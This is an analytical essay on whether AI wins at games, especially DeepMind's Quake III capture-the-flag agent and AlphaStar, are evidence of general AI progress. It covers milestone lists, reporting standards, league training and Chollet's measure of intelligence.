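The AI Index began listing human-level milestones in 2017. Its next report described the list as a timeline of cases in which AI "reached or beat human-level performance" (AI Index, 2018). Stanford HAI's *2018 AI Index Report* (2018), a web page introducing the same report, also included "significant progress towards" human performance. Neither description requires a minimum number of games, a particular standard of human opponent or an independent check.

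Capture the flag was one of four results the AI Index added to its list of milestones in 2018. The entry largely shortens the preprint's abstract, including the phrase "human-like behaviours such as navigating, following, and defending". To its credit, the AI Index noted that the game was modified and left out the claim about human-level intelligence. It also warned readers not to over-interpret the list.

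The human standard varies enormously from entry to entry:

- For chess in 1997, it was the world champion.
- For Dota 2 in 2018, it was amateur teams, and the entry itself notes that the agent had failed to beat professionals.
- For labelling photographs, it was an error rate of "about 5%". The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) later explained that this baseline came from a single graduate student, who looked at 500 images and then labelled 1,500 more.
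- For AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, which joined the list in 2019, the entry mentions no human performance at all.

DeepMind's comparison with 40 people was unusually thorough by these standards. But a reader who sees capture the flag listed below chess could reasonably assume that the agent had beaten a champion.

The AI Index kept its capture-the-flag entry unchanged in 2019, although the *Science* paper and the agents with delayed reactions had since appeared. It also repeated the outdated statement that OpenAI's Dota 2 agent had failed to beat a professional team. Entries seem to have stayed the same once they were listed, whether later work made the results look stronger or weaker.

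By 2021 the AI Index's chapter on technical performance had neither a list of milestones nor a section on games. It focused on benchmarks in fields such as vision, language and speech, where many systems take the same test and a chart can show scores rising over the years. A single tournament with an agent that nobody else has tested fits poorly in such a chapter. This probably explains the absence of Quake III better than any change of mind about it.

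Press lists can have even looser standards. GamesBeat included Quake III in its review of AI's achievements in games in 2018. It also included two StarCraft II bots that beat the game's strongest built-in opponent 90 per cent of the time but were competitive only against people at least two tiers below the top.

The AI Index's 2019 report also contains a much better way to define a milestone. The AI Index and the forecasting site Metaculus asked the public whether a single language model would average at least 90 per cent on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, by May 2020. Because the question specifies the test, the score and the deadline, and rules out combining several models, anyone can check afterwards whether it happened.

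A similar question for shooters might be whether, by a given date, a pair of agents will win at least half of 100 capture-the-flag games against pairs from the top 1 per cent of a public ladder, on maps new to both sides. Researchers would have to choose the human group and the number of games before they knew the result, so that they could not pick the most flattering description of it.

### What a report should state

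In 2020, Volz and Naujoks called for reporting standards for game-playing AI. Seven facts are especially useful for judging a claim that an agent matches or beats people. The table covers them for the FTW agent and for DeepMind's 2025 comparison of SIMA 2 with first-time players of Minecraft and ASKA.

| What to state | FTW agent (2018) | SIMA 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Human group | 40 people with experience of first-person games | People who had played video games, but neither of these two |
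| Amount of play | Seven test games per person | First attempts at tasks, from a sample of 16 in Minecraft and 25 in ASKA |
| Interface | The agent saw 84 × 84 pixels and acted 15 times a second. People had a sharper picture and finer controls. | The agent saw the screen and produced key presses and mouse movements. |
| Practice | People had two games and each agent about 450,000. | People had written instructions. The agent had no training in either game, but had trained on others. |
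| Rules removed or changed | One weapon, fewer pickups and no communication between players | Separate tasks with time limits instead of a whole game |
| Whether the agent was fixed | Yes | Yes |
| Release of code or agents | DeepMind's 2019 announcement links to a paper and a video, but not to code or agents. | Limited preview for some academics and game developers |

The FTW agent beat experienced players of other shooters at a game they had barely practised, while SIMA 2 came close to beginners on short tasks, so neither result is simply "human-level". Without the first and fourth rows, a reader could easily rank the two results on the same scale.

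How long a result is likely to hold depends partly on whether the agent was fixed or kept learning. A fixed agent's score can fall once people learn its habits. If an agent keeps learning, its score may be out of date within a week, so researchers should report the test date or the agent's version.

Releasing agents lets other people continue the test, as the Doom organisers did when they brought back the 2016 winners. Without access to the FTW agents, nobody outside DeepMind can do the same for capture the flag, or find out how professional Quake players would do against them.

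Most of the facts in the FTW column were public from the start, but they were in the preprint's supplement, which few people read. The main text doesn't give the number of people or how many games each one played, and it doesn't mention their two practice games. The essentials would have fitted into one sentence of the abstract: pairs of agents beat pairs drawn from 40 people with experience of shooters, who had ten minutes to practise a simplified version of Quake III with one weapon.

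## Is winning these games a sign of general progress?

A win at capture the flag could mean that a training method has improved, that an agent has become more general, or that wider abilities will soon follow. DeepMind suggested all three. In the 2019 announcement, Jaderberg and colleagues called their research contributions "general" and looked forward to others building on them in different environments. In the preprint, they stressed that the agents coped with new maps, teammates and opponents, and wrote that the results brought human-level intelligence closer.

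Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. A training method can be general even if every agent it produces is narrow. Luo and colleagues give the example of DreamerV3, which learns more than 150 tasks with the same training settings but needs a separate network for each. An agent that can already do many things also doesn't show how soon AI will learn to do others.

### The case for team shooters

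In these games, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, as the FTW agents' aim did to some extent. This weakens the usual argument that winning shows general progress, which is that the games combine sight, memory, timing and dealing with other players, so an agent that lacks any of these abilities should lose. Canaan and colleagues report that Mike Cook had a similar worry about OpenAI's Dota 2 agent, whose skill in team fights might give the illusion that it was good at the whole game.

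Success in a game with both teammates and opponents is better evidence about the training method than about the agents' abilities. According to Jaderberg and colleagues, nobody had previously succeeded in training a single network by trial and error for such a game. DeepMind's method could do it, whichever abilities its agents relied on.

The FTW agent also learned from images, which any game with a screen can supply, so this part of the method should carry over to other games. It coped with unseen maps too, so it had clearly learned more than a list of routes. That result matters because agents can memorise their training levels without learning to play new ones well. Luo and colleagues cite Procgen, a set of 16 game-like environments with automatically generated levels, which exposed this problem. But they also point out that good play on new levels doesn't show that an agent could play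 a different game, where the actions and goals may change.

Another argument is that opponents adapt. An agent can repeat a trick in an Atari game forever, but a learning opponent should learn to counter it. Jaderberg and colleagues call this a "natural curriculum" that forces agents to become robust. But it only corrects weaknesses that the opponents discover, and DeepMind's two professional testers found one that 30 agents had missed in years of play. DeepMind's next big game project changed the training in a way that addressed this problem.

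### From capture the flag to StarCraft

In December 2018, five months after the capture-the-flag preprint, DeepMind's agent AlphaStar played StarCraft II against two professional players and beat each of them 5–0. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the other's buildings.

DeepMind has described the connection between its capture the flag agent and AlphaStar in different ways. The announcement, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), describes the new training method as an extension of population-based and multi-agent learning. A few months later, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote that ideas from capture the flag "form a foundation" of AlphaStar. The full research paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, only calls the earlier work "related". Jaderberg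 and Czarnecki worked on both agents, so some influence is very likely, but the agents differed in many ways.

| | FTW agent | AlphaStar (final version) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | First-person image | List of units and an overview map |
| Human recordings | None | 971,000 games |
| Reward | 13 events, with values that training adjusted | Win, draw or loss, plus bonuses for following human strategies |
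| Opponents in training | The other agents in a population of 30 | Current agents, saved earlier versions and agents that look for weaknesses |
| Weak agents | Copied stronger ones | Main agents never started again, but agents that looked for weaknesses often did |
| Teammates | One or more | None |

AlphaStar and the FTW agent mainly share the idea of learning against many different opponents, and that idea has other sources too. Vinyals and colleagues trace part of AlphaStar's method to fictitious play, which dates from 1951 and has a player learn the best response to all of an opponent's past strategies.

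AlphaStar's training took place in a "league" that kept frozen copies of earlier agents. If agent A is choosing an opponent, its chance of choosing B is

P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

where the sum covers every available opponent C, and the function f determines which opponents the agent prefers. Suppose A beats one opponent 90 per cent of the time, another 50 per cent and another 10 per cent. With x as A's chance of winning, the choice of f has a large effect:

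| Rule | Opponent A beats 90% of the time | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Prefer close matches: f(x) = x(1 − x) | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Prefer hard opponents: f(x) = (1 − x)² | 1% | 23% | 76% |

The FTW agents' training favoured close matches. AlphaStar's main agents played about half of their games under a rule that favoured the opponents most likely to beat them. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent trained for a high average win rate can ignore a rare strategy that beats it, while an agent that keeps meeting its hardest opponents can't.

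DeepMind also added "exploiters", agents that try to find weaknesses. One kind played only against the current main agents. Once it could beat all three of them more than 70 per cent of the time, or had run out of time, the league saved a copy and the exploiter started again. DeepMind had in effect built the work of its two professional testers into the training. It found it worthwhile to train some opponents specifically to look for tricks, which also counts against the idea that opponents that adapt are enough to make an agent robust.

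AlphaStar was tested on StarCraft II's public ladder, a kind of comparison that the capture-the-flag study lacked. It ranked above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 active players on the European server, but this ranking is based on only 30 final games with each of the game's three races. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games did not measure whether people could learn to exploit the agent by playing it repeatedly.

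Much of AlphaStar's strength came from copying people. Copying alone placed it above 84 per cent of players, and Vinyals and colleagues call human data "critical" to what followed. One of the most striking things about the FTW agents was that they had learned without any human recordings. AlphaStar also played without a teammate, so it couldn't have drawn on whatever the FTW agents had learned about cooperation.

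Other researchers have since used league training. *Prioritized League Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* (2024) adapts it to large teams whose members have different abilities. It also mentions smaller versions that other groups made to avoid the large computing cluster the original requires.

It is harder to see how earlier game-playing agents influenced today's general-purpose game models. SIMA 2, Game-TARS and NitroGen all learned mainly by copying people. SIMA 2 then improved through reinforcement learning. AlphaStar was trained in the same order, but Vinyals and colleagues note that the original AlphaGo had already started with human games. If SIMA 2 has an ancestor among DeepMind's game agents, AlphaGo is a better candidate than the FTW agent.

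The lineage from the Quake capture-the-flag agents to AlphaStar is good evidence that capture the flag helped improve a training method for competitive games, but not that the agents became more general. AlphaStar was a new network that could not play Quake.

### Skill that practice can buy

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a system's skill depends on its prior knowledge and practice as well as its ability to learn. Developers can build in knowledge or add practice almost without limit. ARC Prize, which runs tests based on Chollet's ideas, says that skill gained this way hides how well a system generalises.

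Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of that proposal, quotes the definition, which takes account of a range of tasks, prior knowledge, experience and the difficulty of generalising. Without the technical details, the formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

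Chollet defines these quantities with algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that a learner could not get from the simplest account of its training. If the test only repeats the training, the difficulty is zero, and even a perfect score does not show that the learner can generalise.

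Suppose two agents start a new game with 10 units of useful knowledge each and reach the same skill, one after 10 units of experience and the other after 990. Each agent's score is divided by its knowledge plus experience, which is 20 for the first and 1,000 for the second, so the first counts as 50 times as intelligent on this task.

By this standard, the FTW agent's 450,000 games of practice count heavily against it. Its test mazes were also not very hard to generalise to, because the same program generated them and the training mazes. But the 450,000 games can't be compared directly with the human players' ten minutes. Chollet's measure counts only information that is useful and new to the learner, and the agent's later games must have repeated a great deal. The people also brought much more prior knowledge, including years of moving around buildings and, in many cases, years of playing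 shooters. They were probably still far more efficient learners, but nobody can reliably measure the difference.

Generalisation is hard to measure, which is a serious weakness of Chollet's proposal. *On a measure of intelligence* objects that its author has never heard of anyone measuring it. Chollet's formula relies on finding the shortest program for a problem, and no general procedure can do that for every problem, so researchers can't calculate the formula directly and need a practical substitute.

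Chollet's substitute was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. A solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. Because each puzzle has a different rule, practice should help much less than in a game with fixed rules.

By 2026, AI models had near-perfect scores on the original version, so *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether those scores reflect the ability that the puzzles are supposed to measure. A model that has learned a rule should be able to apply it to closely related problems, and producing one correct grid doesn't prove that it can. A test designed to avoid the problem with games therefore now faces a similar question, and its successors may too.

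One could also reply to Chollet that a company that wants a machine to do a job may not care how much practice the machine needed, provided it can afford the training. ARC Prize calls automating most economically valuable work a useful goal, though it rejects this as a measure of intelligence. If developers could train agents to do thousands of jobs, one after another, the effects would be enormous even if no agent learned efficiently.

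Chollet's argument therefore weakens the claim that the FTW agent was general more than the claim that wider abilities would follow, because the second claim depends partly on how much practice developers can provide for other tasks.

### When the score measures something else

A test can also mislead because its score reflects a different ability from the one it is named for. Chess is the classic example. Canaan and colleagues recall that many people regarded it as a representative measure of both human and computer intelligence until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue relied heavily on searching through possible moves, and it judged positions using rules from human experts. Winning at chess may be some evidence of a person's ability to plan, but a machine can win through a very different process.

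Canaan and colleagues cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warned that people tend to infer general competence from performance on one task. If a program is the world's best Go player, we expect it to manage on a board of a different size, because a person could. The AI researcher Gary Marcus found that DeepMind's Go programs could not handle such variations without more training. People could make the same mistake about an agent that wins at capture the flag, since a person who did so could probably explain the rules, teach a friend and play a passable game of another shooter.

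After AlphaStar beat two professionals, DeepMind at first concluded that it had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. AlphaStar had averaged 277 actions a minute, against 390 for one of its opponents, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of both professionals, which the average did not show. In these matches, AlphaStar could also see all its visible units across the map at once, while human players had to move a camera.

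For the ladder games, Vinyals and colleagues limited the agent to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds and made it use a camera view. It still ranked above 99.8 per cent of players. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, the other professional it had beaten, said that its control no longer felt superhuman, though he was by then an author of the paper. This is a good answer to the objection, because the agent was still excellent after the researchers removed much of its suspected advantage.

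In smaller experiments by Vinyals and colleagues, the agent played worse under a tighter limit on how often it could act, as expected, but also under a looser one. They suggest that the looser limit may have led it to focus more on refining its control of individual units and less on learning varied strategies. This supports the suspicion that fast, precise play can replace strategy in training as well as in matches.

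Critics can take this line of argument too far. Canaan and colleagues point out that every program ultimately follows instructions, so critics could dismiss any result as mere calculation. The objection is useful only if they offer another testable explanation for the result, such as aim or reaction time.

### Games that suit the laboratory

Researchers choose their games selectively. Canaan and colleagues write that games suit AI because they have formal rules and often a clear reward. A fast simulator also helps, and Quake III was much easier to run in bulk than Counter-Strike. If laboratories choose problems that suit their methods, a series of wins will make those methods look more widely useful than they are.

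In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM created TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing itself and came within a point of matching a former world champion over 40 games. Tesauro named robot control and financial trading as possible applications, but cautioned that success there might be limited. A backgammon program can compute exactly how each move changes the board and play as many games as needed, whereas a trading program can't replay the market to find out what would have happened if it had bought a different share.

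The best reply is that the techniques may be general even if the test is convenient. Vinyals and colleagues say that AlphaStar's learning algorithm can be applied to any reinforcement learning problem and its league to any multiplayer setting. They also acknowledge that copying people works only where there are many recordings, and that choosing which features of a strategy to copy required knowledge of StarCraft. However, a technique that can be applied elsewhere may not work well there, especially if practice is slow or dangerous.

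The arguments bear on the three claims very differently:

| Argument | The training method improved | The agent became more general | Wider abilities will soon follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game combines many demands | Some support | Weak support, because aim can replace other abilities | Little support |
| The agent learned from images and coped with new maps | Good support | Good support within one game | Little support |
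| Opponents adapt | Some support | Weak support, because the testers still found a weakness | Little support |
| AlphaStar used related training | The best support | No support | Some support, for other competitive games |
| Practice can buy skill | Little objection | Serious objection | Serious objection where practice is scarce |
| The score may measure something else | Some objection | Serious objection | Serious objection |
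| Laboratories choose convenient games | Some objection | Little direct bearing | Serious objection |

### Theorems without shooters

Canaan and colleagues noted in 2019 that some people saw playing many different games as a necessary step towards artificial general intelligence. Events in 2026 make this much harder to believe. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's general-purpose AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). It was part of a wider wave of AI results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved within six months.

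Advanced mathematics evidently doesn't require skill at team shooters, since Claude can do it and no published result shows Claude beating people at such a game. That skill isn't sufficient either, because the FTW agent had it but could not read a sentence or prove a theorem.

This rules out the strictest version of the milestone claim, but something can be a useful sign without being necessary or sufficient. For example, a cough makes it more likely that someone has a cold, even though many people with colds don't cough and many coughs have other causes. Similarly, a win at capture the flag is a sign of general ability only if it makes other abilities more likely.

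How strongly a win suggests general progress depends on how the agent learned to play. A win by a specialist that has practised one game for years, as in DeepMind's result, is little evidence of ability at anything else. A general-purpose model winning at a team shooter it had never seen would be much better evidence, because it would have had to acquire the necessary abilities elsewhere.

The contrast with mathematics also suggests that abilities develop unevenly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, failed in real time at most of the minigames it could solve without time pressure. A model may also be able to write a shooter but be too slow to play one well. Luo and colleagues describe an Anthropic engineer's report that Claude Fable 5.2 produced the first version of a playable first-person shooter, *Saltline*, from a single prompt in about eight hours.

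Some of this unevenness may have superficial causes. If a model understands the game but chooses the right action three seconds late, faster hardware or a separate controller might help. Laboratories may also have put far less effort into shooters than into mathematics. General-purpose models have become extremely good at mathematics without playing team shooters well, but this doesn't show that they are incapable of it.

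Mathematics, like the games that laboratories used to choose, can provide a clear score without a human judge, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. How easily and reliably a task can be checked may be a better guide to how quickly AI improves at it than how hard it seems to people. If so, capture the flag and mathematics advanced partly for the same reason, and their success is not a reason to expect rapid progress in work that is slow or difficult to check.

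### Did the games predict anything?

People have made predictions based on game results for decades, but most were too vague to test. Canaan and colleagues found that journalists speculated about Deep Blue, although its developers avoided doing so in their paper. A New York Times writer imagined successors called "Deeper Blue" and "Deepest Blue", which might want fame and even become conscious. This prediction had no deadline, so it is impossible to say whether it has failed.

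DeepMind's predictions were more sensible, but it also gave no date or probability for wider use in the capture-the-flag preprint or the AlphaStar papers. When it announced AlphaStar in 2019, it did at least say it hoped that techniques for predicting long sequences of actions would help with weather forecasting, climate modelling and language.

AI later made great progress in weather forecasting and language, but by other methods. DeepMind's 2023 weather model, GraphCast, learned from decades of weather records rather than by playing against opponents. Large language models learn mostly by predicting text. They use a kind of network called a transformer, which researchers developed for translation in 2017. AlphaStar used a transformer to process its list of units, so in this case language research helped a game agent rather than the reverse.

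DeepMind also hoped that league training would make AI safer in fields such as energy by finding strategies that rarely go wrong. The ladder games could not test this even in StarCraft, because few people could play AlphaStar repeatedly and look for its mistakes.

Game results predicted other game results better than they predicted general progress. When Canaan and colleagues wrote their first draft, people were still clearly better at StarCraft, though some observers were betting that AI would win soon. AlphaStar beat two professionals before the final version came out. OpenAI's Dota 2 agent went from losing to professionals to beating the world champions in under a year. In both cases, a laboratory with a promising method and a lot of computing power was working on the game, so it was reasonable to expect a win.

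Even these predictions could fail. In 2019 Jaderberg and colleagues said that their agents were starting to challenge DeepMind's researchers at the full game of Quake III, but DeepMind does not appear to have since published a win over strong players. We also hear more about the projects that succeed, which makes the record look better than it is.

A fair test of whether game results help predict AI progress would compare dated forecasts by people who relied on those results with dated forecasts by people who ignored them. Without that comparison, a correct forecast shows little, because someone who just expected AI to keep improving would also have been right about much of what happened. So far, there is little sign that the capture-the-flag result helped anyone predict what AI would do outside games.

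### A narrower defence

Team shooters can still be worthwhile tests without measuring general intelligence. Unlike a written exam, they test whether an agent can act quickly among other agents when it sees only part of the situation. Vinyals and colleagues make a similar case for StarCraft, pointing out that robots and self-driving cars also have to make real-time decisions with incomplete information.

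The recent results support at least half of this defence. Some models do better than their rivals when a game pauses for each decision but worse when it keeps running, so a timed test provides information that an untimed one misses. This is a more modest but much better reason to use shooters than the one in DeepMind's abstract.

There is weaker evidence that including other players makes the test more informative. In ROAR, Gemini's score also fell sharply in the level it played alone, so a simple timed game might reveal most of the same problem with less work. To justify the extra work of a team game, researchers would have to find models that act quickly enough alone but fail with a partner or against an opponent who adapts. Hösch and colleagues' agents, which lost most of their matches to human teams, are a possible example, but a language model directed them, so slow decisions may have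 contributed to the losses.

For some purposes, a more realistic test would be better. For example, a machine's ability to drive should be tested in traffic or a good simulation of it. But opponents in a shooter deliberately look for weaknesses and exploit them, whereas other drivers usually try to avoid a collision. Few inexpensive, harmless tests put an agent under that kind of pressure, and people can take part in this one on equal terms if researchers set up the match carefully.
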